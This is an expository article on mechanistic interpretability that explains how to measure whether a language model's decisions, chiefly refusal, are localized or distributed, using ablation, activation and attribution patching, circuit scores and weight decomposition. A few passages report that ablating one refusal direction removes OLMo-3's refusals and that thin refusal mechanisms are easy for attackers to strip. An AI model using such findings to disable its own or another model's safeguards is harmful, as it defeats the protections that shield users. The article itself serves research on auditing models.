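# Measuring how localized or distributed a model's decisions are

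## What it means for a decision to be localized or distributed

A decision in a language model is localized when a few of the model's internal parts account for it, and distributed when it depends on many parts. Determining which is the case is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computation. The distinction matters most for behaviours that people want to inspect or change separately from the model's other behaviours, such as refusing a dangerous request or telling a lie.

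Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. It will write one for either product alone, so the network has to combine the two words somewhere between the prompt and the first word of the reply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces where this happens. Anthropic had trained the model to open its refusals with "I apologize", so the first "I" is a fair proxy for the decision. The trace from that word led back through features for refusal to features for harm, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to represent one concept. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features, in several loose groups, were repeatedly influential. That is a tiny share of the 30 million features in the researchers' dictionary but still many more than one, so whether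 the decision counts as localized depends on how the term is defined.

### The parts of a transformer

Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, while the MLP block processes one token at a time through many simple units called neurons. Both take the token's running vector, called the residual stream, as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

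Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $\ell$ add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum lets an analyst split the computation into contributions from individual parts. But each term depends on the terms before it, so deleting an early term also changes later ones, and the effect of removing a part may not equal the amount it added.

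Layers, heads and neurons are built into the architecture, but analysts have to find the other kinds of part. A direction is a line in the space of possible activity vectors along which the model represents some concept, and several directions together span a subspace. Features, in the strict sense, are directions from a learned dictionary. Researchers turned to them partly because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons (superposition). Sets of weights can also be parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of attention layers into small components and finds that these usually span several heads, which suggests that computations do not always divide along the borders between heads.

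### Ablation, patching, attribution and circuits

Ablation means replacing a part's activity with a fixed value, such as zero or an average, and measuring what changes. For example, a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris". An experimenter can set one attention head to its average activity over many prompts and measure how far the score for "Paris" falls. The choice of replacement value can affect the result. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a part whose activity always lies on a circle. Its average is the centre of the circle, a value the rest of the network may never have received in training. Some of the damage could therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from losing the part.

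Activation patching copies a part's activity from one run of the model into another. For example, we can run the France prompt and save the model's activity, then run the same prompt about Italy with one head's activity taken from the France run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that head carried information about the country. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between the two answers' scores, because a part that raises both scores equally doesn't change the gap.

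*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applied the same experiment to refusals. It took harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused and patched in attention head outputs from prompts that the model answered. Patching the strongest heads flipped the decision in only 3 of 49 cases, which the paper interprets as a sign that refusal is distributed across many layers. That is plausible, but the patches changed only the last token of the prompt, and a decision already stored at earlier tokens would produce the same low number.

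An attribution score estimates how much one part of a model contributed to an output. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph of such scores in which "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Another route goes more directly from Dallas to Austin, so two mechanisms contribute to the answer. The graph describes an interpretable stand-in for the model, so it is a hypothesis about the model itself. When the researchers tested it by suppressing the "Dallas" features in the real model, the "Texas" features weakened and the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

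A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections said to carry out a behaviour, and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when it runs alone. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text using two attention heads. Suppose "D" was followed by "urs" (together the start of "Dursley") earlier in a passage, and "D" now appears again. One head has recorded at "urs" that the previous token was "D". The other head finds that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

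Claims about circuits usually come down to three properties. A set of parts is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated or run on a contrasting input, and specific if removing it harms this behaviour much more than others. Barez and colleagues turn the first two into scores. With $M$ as any measure of the behaviour, averaged over prompts, and $S$ as the set of parts:

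$$\text{necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})} \qquad \text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(\text{all but } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, 20 when $S$ is ablated, and 48 when only $S$ still works normally. The necessity of $S$ is then (80 − 20)/80, or 0.75, and its sufficiency is 48/80, or 0.6. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating $S$ lowers refusal by 60 points and arithmetic performance by 15, specificity is 60/75, or 0.8. These scores mean little unless they are compared with the scores of random sets of the same size, a comparison Barez and colleagues also recommend.

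### A matter of degree

We can measure how localized a decision is by ranking the parts by how much of an effect each accounts for and computing $C(k)$, the share that the top $k$ account for together. If one part accounts for the whole effect, $C(1) = 1$. If $n$ parts contribute equally, $C(k) = k/n$, a straight line. Real decisions fall in between, and the faster $C(k)$ rises, the more localized the decision is.

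Many attention heads contribute to refusal in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, though one clearly leads. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much each head writes onto the model's refusal direction just before the reply begins. The top head supplies 11.7% of the heads' total, the top ten supply 45%, and reaching 80% takes 67 heads. These figures exclude the MLP blocks, which contribute 38% of the whole write onto that direction.

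The same refusal looks concentrated when counted in directions instead of heads. Ablating the single refusal direction took OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25% to zero and changed its score on moral judgment by only 0.02. The model refuses little to begin with, so the drop is less dramatic than it sounds. The two results are compatible because many heads can write to the same direction. A claim that refusal is distributed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the unit counted, such as heads or directions.

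A decision can also involve many units because they are copies of one another. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) replaces a block of units in a layer with an approximation of limited rank, which is roughly the number of independent operations the approximation can contain. At layer 0, rank 4 restores 95% of the block's effect. The layer has only a handful of distinct operations, each repeated across about 180 units, and a single unit tracks its operation with a correlation above 0.9. At layers 9 and 10, the same recovery needs a rank of about 256, and no single unit reproduces an operation. Counting active units would not distinguish the redundancy at layer 0 from the code in these later layers, which is distributed in the strict sense.

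The location of the relevant heads also varies by model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines heads that write onto a direction shared by refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. The top-scoring heads are in the last fifth of the network in the Llama and Qwen models it tested, but range from 12% to 60% of the way through in Gemma.

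### Reading, intervening and editing

A decision can be localized in three senses. Representational localization means that someone can read the relevant information from a few parts of the model, typically with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activity. Causal localization means that intervening on a few parts changes the behaviour. Editable localization means that updating a few weights can change the behaviour, preferably in a way that persists when the input is reworded and doesn't affect other behaviours.

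A toy network shows how the answers can differ. It receives a request with a harm level $x$ between 0 and 1, and eleven hidden units each copy $x$. The output is a weighted sum in which the first ten units each have weight 1/10 and the eleventh has weight 0. The network refuses when the sum exceeds 0.5.

A probe on the eleventh unit reads the harm level perfectly, yet ablating that unit does nothing. The information is readable there and has no causal role. Among the ten units that count, a request with $x = 1$ gives a total of 1. Setting one unit to zero leaves 0.9, and the network still refuses; five have to go before it answers. So any one unit is enough for reading, while control is shared across ten. (Any six of the ten are sufficient for refusing this request, which makes 210 different six-unit sets that could each pass for "the" circuit.)

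A decision can be localized for editing but distributed for intervention. The refusal threshold is a single number, and lowering it to 0.3 makes the network refuse milder requests as well, even though no single hidden unit controls refusal. The reverse can also happen. If the ten units feed into one final unit, intervening on that unit alone determines every decision. But if the harm level comes from a table of a thousand topics, each with its own weight, correcting all the ratings would take a thousand changes.

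Part of a model can carry information relevant to a decision without controlling it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studies Mamba models, which process text without attention. In five of them, a probe on one internal quantity, the step size, separates harmful from harmless prompts with a score between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the paper concludes that the step size is a readout, not the site that controls refusal. Causal and editable locations can also differ. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares where factual recall happens with where edits succeed, layer by layer, and finds a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another.

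A mechanism with few parts is easier to inspect and edit, which helps safety, but it is also easier for an attacker to break. Reblitz-Richardson argues that refusal in OLMo-3 is easy to remove because the control is thin and nearly separate from the model's moral understanding. A distributed mechanism is probably harder to disable, but it is also harder to audit. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction able to steer refusal may be only one of several structures that represent it, so finding one does not prove that the rest have been found. The degree of concentration can also change. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) finds that skills often do not correspond to any removable set of components, and tries a training penalty that pushes them into one.

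To measure how localized a decision is, researchers first choose the behaviour to study and the parts of the model to count. They then score each part and summarize the scores in a number. They test that number by removing parts, and look for what it leaves out by searching for backups and counting the dimensions involved. They can then compare the findings on refusal and deception and ask what these imply for editing, training and monitoring models.

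## Choosing the behaviour and the parts to count

Before measuring how localized a decision is, a researcher has to choose a numerical measure of the behaviour, prompts to compare, a kind of part to count, and other tasks as controls. Each choice affects the result, and changing the kind of part can reverse it. For example, refusal in OLMo-3 is spread over heads but concentrated in one direction.

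### Turning a behaviour into a number

The most direct measure of refusal, and the one people usually care about, is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. But each request counts as either refused or answered, so the rate hides small contributions. The toy network described earlier still refuses a fully harmful request after losing any one of its ten working units, so a researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

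A logit difference, the gap between the scores of two rival next words, avoids this problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use it to study whether verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", the measure is

$$m = \text{logit}(\textit{are}) - \text{logit}(\textit{is})$$

A part that slightly favours "are" raises $m$ slightly, so small contributions show up. The drawback is that two words have to stand for the whole behaviour, which works for grammar but is less reliable for refusal. A researcher might compare "I", as the start of "I apologize", with the first word of a helpful reply, but a model can open with "I" and then help, or start helpfully and decline a sentence later. It seems worth checking that the logit difference predicts actual refusals before relying on it.

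Some behaviours have no obvious rival word to compare with the answer. For questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues instead used the sum of the model's five highest scores. With this sum, unlike with a gap between two scores, parts can be counted even if they have no effect on which answer scores highest.

### What the prompts hold fixed

Most scoring methods compare a prompt that elicits the behaviour with a near copy that doesn't. A part whose activity is the same on both prompts gets no credit, even if the behaviour depends heavily on it, so the choice of prompts determines which parts can be counted.

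The choice of contrasting prompt can affect which parts score highly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses multiple-choice science questions, and its contrasting prompt repeats the question but reorders the answers so that the correct letter changes. A part that recalls the relevant science while processing the question does the same thing on both prompts, so it scores near zero, while parts that match an answer to its letter score highly. The resulting circuit is therefore probably closer to one for picking letters than to one for science.

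The same applies to refusal. Comparing a request for an advertisement about mixing bleach and ammonia with a request for a poem would pick up parts that deal with chemistry and advertising. Comparing the same request with one for an advertisement about bleach alone comes closer to isolating the parts that respond to harm. Researchers who can't construct such pairs can use zero activity as the baseline instead. Arora and colleagues tried this and still found small circuits of neurons, though researchers who use a zero baseline lose control over what the comparison isolates.

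### Superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network represents "this request is harmful" as the direction (0.8, 0.6). When the concept is present, the first neuron has activity 0.8 and the second has 0.6. Later layers read the concept by weighting the two activities $n_1$ and $n_2$ in the same proportions:

$$0.8\,n_1 + 0.6\,n_2 = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1$$

The concept is one part if we count directions but two if we count neurons, because setting the first neuron to zero lowers the reading to 0.36 and setting the second to zero lowers it to 0.64.

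The same two neurons can also represent a second concept, "this request is in French", using the direction (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to the harm direction. Its reading is 1 for a French request and 0 for a request that is only harmful. Setting the first neuron to zero also lowers the French reading by 0.36. Removing the harm direction takes the harm reading to zero and leaves the French reading unchanged. So the same representation is distributed and unspecific when the parts counted are neurons, but localized and specific when they are directions.

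So far, the example has two concepts and two neurons, and the concepts are spread across both neurons only because their directions don't line up with them. Superposition means fitting in more concepts than there are neurons. With three concepts and two neurons, the three directions lie in a plane and can't all be at right angles. If they are 120 degrees apart, each concept shifts the readings of the other two by −0.5 when it is present. This does little harm if later layers ignore negative readings and the concepts rarely occur together. But even a correctly identified direction isn't perfectly specific, because removing it also lowers the readings of the other two concepts from 1 to 0.75.

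### Six tasks counted two ways

Li and Subramani measured how much the kind of part matters in five real models with two to four billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, working out which of two named people receives an object, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

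For each task, they took 1,000 examples, scored every part on each example, and kept the top 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts (between 234 and 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (between about 229,000 and 350,000 per model). They ran all of this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate a part's effect from how sensitive the output is to that part's activity.

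They then measured three things. The first was consistency, or how far the same parts recur from one example to the next. With $S$ as the task's circuit and $C_i$ as the circuit for example $i$, reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that lies in the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They also measured necessity, using 200 fresh examples per task. Removing almost any tenth of a network does some damage, so they subtracted the damage from a size-matched control, a random set of parts from outside the circuit with the same number and mix of types. With $A$ as accuracy:

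$$\text{necessity} = \frac{A(\text{random set ablated}) - A(\text{circuit ablated})}{A(\text{intact})}$$

If a model scores 90% intact, 75% without a random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is 45/90, or 0.5. The definition from Barez and colleagues described earlier would give 0.67, because it leaves out the comparison with the random set.

Finally, they measured the specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated instead. A gap near zero means that the circuit matters about as much to its own task as the other tasks' circuits do on average.

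| Parts counted | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse is true of neuron circuits. These ablations set activity to zero. Replacing activity with its average instead gave gaps of 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 points for neurons under EAP-IG, so the contrast doesn't depend on the replacement value.

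Much of the result for heads and blocks seems to come from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its parts is only about 24. Under EAP-IG, over 90% of the parts in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks, so circuits for different tasks could not differ much. RelP selected many more heads in the Gemma models, and the specificity gap there rose to about 13 points, but it stayed near zero in Llama and Qwen.

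The MLP blocks also weaken the random control at this level. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit under EAP-IG contained all of them. A control set drawn from outside that circuit has no MLP blocks, so it can't match the circuit's mix of component types. Some of the 0.56 may arise because removing MLP blocks does more damage than removing heads. The specificity gap doesn't use the random control. Neither problem affects the neuron circuits much, because a model has many neurons to draw from.

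The few heads and blocks unique to one task's circuit were mostly not specific to that task, since ablating them usually hurt the other tasks at least as much. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its unique parts were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25%.

### Parts that recur without deciding anything

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with learned features as the parts, and the results suggest that the neuron circuits are not mostly noise, despite their low reuse. In the task about who receives an object, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each example's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select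 the name vary from example to example.

A refusal study could make the same mistake if all its harmful prompts had similar wording. The model parts used on every prompt might respond to the wording, while the parts that detect poison or fraud might each be used on only some of the prompts. High reuse of a part is therefore useful evidence only if the part is also shown to be necessary for refusal.

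The choice of control tasks matters in a similar way. The neuron circuits for the easy and hard science questions had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56, measured as the number of parts they share divided by the number in at least one of them. No other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19. Using only the easy questions as a control for the hard ones would probably show much less specificity than using addition. A study of refusal needs both distant controls, such as arithmetic, and close ones, such as harmless questions about dangerous-sounding subjects or refusals for lack of knowledge.

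None of the six tasks involves refusing, lying or writing more than a short answer, and the largest model has four billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to refusal in a large model. The tests still apply there. Without them, researchers can't rule out that a "refusal circuit" is a set of parts the model needs for everything.

### Different circuits for the same task

The scoring method also changes which parts a study finds. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16.

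One of the methods could be wrong. RelP's circuits of heads and blocks had a necessity of only 0.11, which suggests that RelP did poorly with those parts. But both methods could also be right, because a model may contain several sets of parts that do the same job.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D, some other text and then A B C, and should continue with D. They kept the task fixed, varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and looked different, but even repeated runs on the same group of tokens gave different circuits. Circuits found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most groups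 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models on a task with two rules that demonstrably used different parts. The tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result for copying much more convincing, but that result covers only connections between heads and blocks, and the features inside them may still specialize.

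If several sets of parts are interchangeable, a circuit is just one of them, so a part's absence from it is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that part. Results also depend on which connections researchers keep when they test the circuit. Many studies select particular connections but then keep every outgoing connection of the parts involved. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit tested this way may look small and faithful only because the test includes many connections that weren't selected.

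### Heads, neurons, features and directions

Heads and MLP blocks are still a reasonable first choice. A model has few enough of them to test one by one, they need no extra training to find, and heads often have recognizable roles, such as attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Their main weakness is that one MLP block contains thousands of neurons and contributes to almost everything the model does. Whole layers have this weakness to a greater degree.

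Single neurons are fine-grained enough to separate tasks, but studies define "neuron" differently. An MLP block expands a token's vector into a longer list of inner values, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and combines the results into a vector the size of the residual stream. Some studies count the inner values as neurons, and others count the coordinates of the output vector. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, supports both definitions and uses the output coordinates by default.

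The choice of parts to count can greatly change the size of the circuit found. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of inner activities were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates for the same subject-verb agreement tasks. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each inner activity separately and so makes individual neurons more likely to take on distinct roles. The output coordinates are mixtures of these activities, and nothing favours one coordinate over another. Earlier work had often used the output coordinates when comparing neurons with learned features, so some of the features' apparent advantage came from a weak comparison.

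With inner activations and RelP scoring, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely, roughly the same as the number of learned features needed. The count covers only MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how many attention heads the behaviour needs. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two parts.

A second test suggests that these neurons can be meaningful as well as few. Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", much like the groups of learned features that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

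This result is compatible with the 3.9% reuse in the neuron circuits of Li and Subramani, because a small set of neurons can account for each example even if the set changes between examples. The agreement sentences also followed fixed templates, which makes the same neurons more likely to recur.

Learned features are meant to separate concepts held in superposition. In the Gemma 2 2B comparison, feature circuits were about as necessary and specific as neuron circuits with a tenth as many parts, and only slightly more consistent. The feature dictionary also only approximates the model's activity. On those prompts it left between 6% and 53% of the variation unexplained, depending on the layer, and the count misses anything the decision uses in that remainder. A larger dictionary also tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features involved partly depends on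 the dictionary size the researcher chose.

A direction can capture a concept that many neurons and heads share, and removing the direction often has little effect on other concepts. But researchers usually find a direction by contrasting two sets of prompts, so it also reflects any other differences between the sets. Barez and colleagues warn that the direction may be only one of several. It also doesn't identify the parts that compute it, which someone editing a model often wants to know.

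### Pieces of the weights

Neurons, features and directions describe a model's activity. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights that produce the activity. It rewrites each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, or subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and writes a proportional amount along the direction $u_c$. Training favours a set of pieces where only a few are needed on any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output much.

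*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The number of pieces in use stayed roughly constant when the researchers allowed for eight times as many, whereas the number of features grows when more are allowed. This is an important advantage for measuring localization because the count depends less on an arbitrary setting.

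The number of pieces counted, and so how localized the mechanism looks, depends on how strict the test is. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. With all but six pieces switched fully off, the probability rises to 0.895. When an adversarial search could instead switch the other pieces partly back on in the most damaging combination, it fell below 0.0005. A circuit built to withstand such combinations needed 150 pieces. The six are sufficient when the others are fully off, but the researchers regard them as far from a full account of the computation.

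Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, use less by decomposing only the weights that matter on chosen inputs. They chose two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". In a 12-layer model they found 248 relevant pieces, some for one line and some for both. They swapped the output directions of selected pieces, which made the model exchange the two completions with little effect on other text. They note that short memorized sequences are a relatively easy case, and warn that a decomposition can miss mechanisms that duplicate one another, which would make a decision look more localized than it is.

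It is unclear how well parameter decomposition works in larger models. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports much worse results from applying the same method to one weight matrix in each of three models. An AI judge saw four texts on which a piece was active and one taken from another piece's texts, and had to find the odd one out. It scored 37% for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing.

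Cao and colleagues propose a rival method that ties each piece to a feature of the model's activity, and it scored between 57% and 68%. They had a stake in their own method doing better, but they also tried a more favourable way of deciding when the original method's pieces were active, and the pieces from larger models still scored near chance. For now, parameter decomposition looks promising in small models, but using it to draw conclusions about refusal in a large model would require separate evidence that the pieces are meaningful.

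### What a localization claim should state

Other researchers can check a claim that refusal is localized only if it states:

- the number that stands for the behaviour, and its value in the intact model
- the prompts, and what differs within each contrasting pair
- the kind of part, where in the network the researcher measured it, and how many such parts the model has
- the scoring method, the cut-off for including a part, and the value that replaced removed parts
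- the damage from removing random sets of the same size and type
- the effect on control tasks, including at least one closely related to the behaviour
- how many of the parts recur across examples and repeated runs

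## Scoring how much each part contributes

After choosing a behaviour, a pair of prompts and a kind of part, a researcher scores each part by how much it contributes to the behaviour. Intervening on the parts one at a time is the most reliable method, but it is too slow for millions of parts, so many studies estimate the scores from gradients instead. A bad estimate can make a decision look more localized or more distributed than it is.

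### Activation patching

Activation patching, as in the earlier example of France and Italy, copies a part's activity from one run into another. Call part $i$'s activity $a_i$ on a prompt that elicits the behaviour (the clean run) and $a_i'$ on a contrasting prompt (the contrasting run). The part's score is how far the behaviour $m$ falls when $a_i'$ replaces $a_i$ in the clean run and the later layers recompute:

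$$E_i = m(a_i) - m(a_i')$$

Each score takes one extra run of the model per prompt pair. This is manageable for a few hundred attention heads, but the number of runs grows quickly as the parts get smaller. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron at each token separately, which gives 2.7 billion parts for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Attribution patching

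Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the behaviour changes when a part's activity changes slightly, and multiplies it by the difference in activity between the two runs:

$$\hat{E}_i = (a_i - a_i') \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts there are. The estimate is exact if the behaviour changes linearly between the two activities, and can be badly wrong otherwise.

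Suppose the output is $\min(a, 1)$, with $a = 3$ in the clean run and $a = 0$ in the contrasting run. Patching $a$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. The gradient method estimates this effect by multiplying the change in $a$ by the gradient. At $a = 3$ the output has levelled off, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0. At $a = 0$ the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3. Although $a$ fully determines the output, its estimated effect is either zero or three times too large, depending on where the researcher takes the gradient.

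Attention heads can level off in the same way. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its query makes almost no difference, though a large change would. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important parts for this reason. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after.

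They also found that gradient-based estimates can be far too small when a part's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a part raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 2%, the estimated effect is 5 − 4.998 = 0.002, one-fiftieth of the true effect. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, makes such underestimates less likely.

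How much this matters in practice varies a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported an early test that scored the connections between parts, with only a weak relationship between estimated and true effects ($R^2$ = 0.27). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the average error on the five most important parts as a share of the range of true effects. The error was 7% for comparing years in Gemma 2 2B and 69% for recalling facts in Pythia-410M. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 20% for working out which of two people receives an object and 53% for recalling facts.

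They trace most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network, which explains why corrections based only on the part itself do poorly. Their own correction adds a term for how the gradient changes along the patch. With five steps, it reduced Llama's error from 20% to 4% on the task about people, but only from 53% to 49% on facts. A single step would not help with $\min(a, 1)$ either, because at $a = 3$ the output is flat and the gradient isn't changing.

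### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole path between the two activities:

$$E_i^{\text{IG}} = (a_i - a_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{a_i' + t(a_i - a_i')} dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1, the true effect. The formula is always exact for a single part when everything before it is held fixed, but researchers have to approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. With ten steps, Zhang and Wang found an error of 41% on factual recall in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 52% for attribution patching.

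Following a separate path for every part also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task for the heads of a model with eight billion parameters. EAP-IG, one of the two methods that Li and Subramani used, moves all the parts along the path together, so ten steps need only about ten backward passes in total. The scores then no longer equal the effects of patching each part individually, because each gradient comes from a run in which other parts have changed too.

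Relevance patching (RelP) takes little compute, like attribution patching, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for passing credit backward from an output to its inputs. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes versions for transformers that treat the attention pattern and the rescaling between layers as fixed. For a nonlinear function, a common rule uses the output divided by the input as the coefficient. In the example this is 1/3, so the score is again 1. But if $a$ were 2 in the contrasting run, patching would change nothing, so the correct score would be 0. Attribution patching would give 0, while this rule would give (3 − 2) × 1/3, or about 0.33.

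*RelP* (2025) compared both methods with real patching on 100 prompts in each of eight models. Relevance patching was more accurate, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks. But it did poorly with heads and MLP blocks in Li and Subramani's tests, so a method that agrees with patching on one task may not be reliable on another.

### Sharing credit between parts

All of these methods score parts one at a time, which can be misleading when parts interact. Suppose two parts, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the contrasting run, and the output is $\min(a + b, 1)$. Either part is enough, so patching one of them changes nothing and both score 0. If the output is $a \times b$ instead, patching either part reduces the output to 0, so both score 1. The scores add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the output differs by 1 between the two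 runs in both cases.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, always divides up the exact total. Start from the contrasting run and restore the parts to their clean activity one by one, in random order. A part's Shapley value is the average amount by which the behaviour rises when its turn comes. With $P$ as the set of $n$ parts and $v(S)$ as the behaviour when only the parts in $S$ have their clean activity:

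$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In both examples, each part has a Shapley value of 1/2. This makes the Shapley value a natural way to measure what share of a decision the top $k$ parts account for. But it doesn't show whether the parts are interchangeable or both needed, which matters to anyone who wants to disable or protect the behaviour.

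Patching in both directions can distinguish the two cases. Restoring one part in the contrasting run recovers the whole output if the parts are interchangeable, and none of it if both are needed.

The main drawback of the Shapley value is how much computation it takes. Computing it exactly means testing every subset of parts, or about a million runs for 20 parts. Researchers can instead average over a sample of random orders, but even this is practical only when there are few parts or when parts are scored in large groups.

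### Direct and total effects

A part's direct effect is what its output adds to the final score with later parts held fixed. Activation patching measures the part's total effect, which also includes any change it makes to the score through later parts.

Suppose part A adds 0.2 to the output and also drives part B, which adds 0.8. Their direct effects are 0.2 and 0.8. Patching A removes both contributions, so A's total effect is 1, while B's is still 0.8. A therefore ranks below B by direct effect but above it by total effect. The total effects add up to 1.8, more than the whole output, because they count B's 0.8 twice. Dividing each total effect by this sum gives the parts' relative sizes, not their shares of the behaviour.

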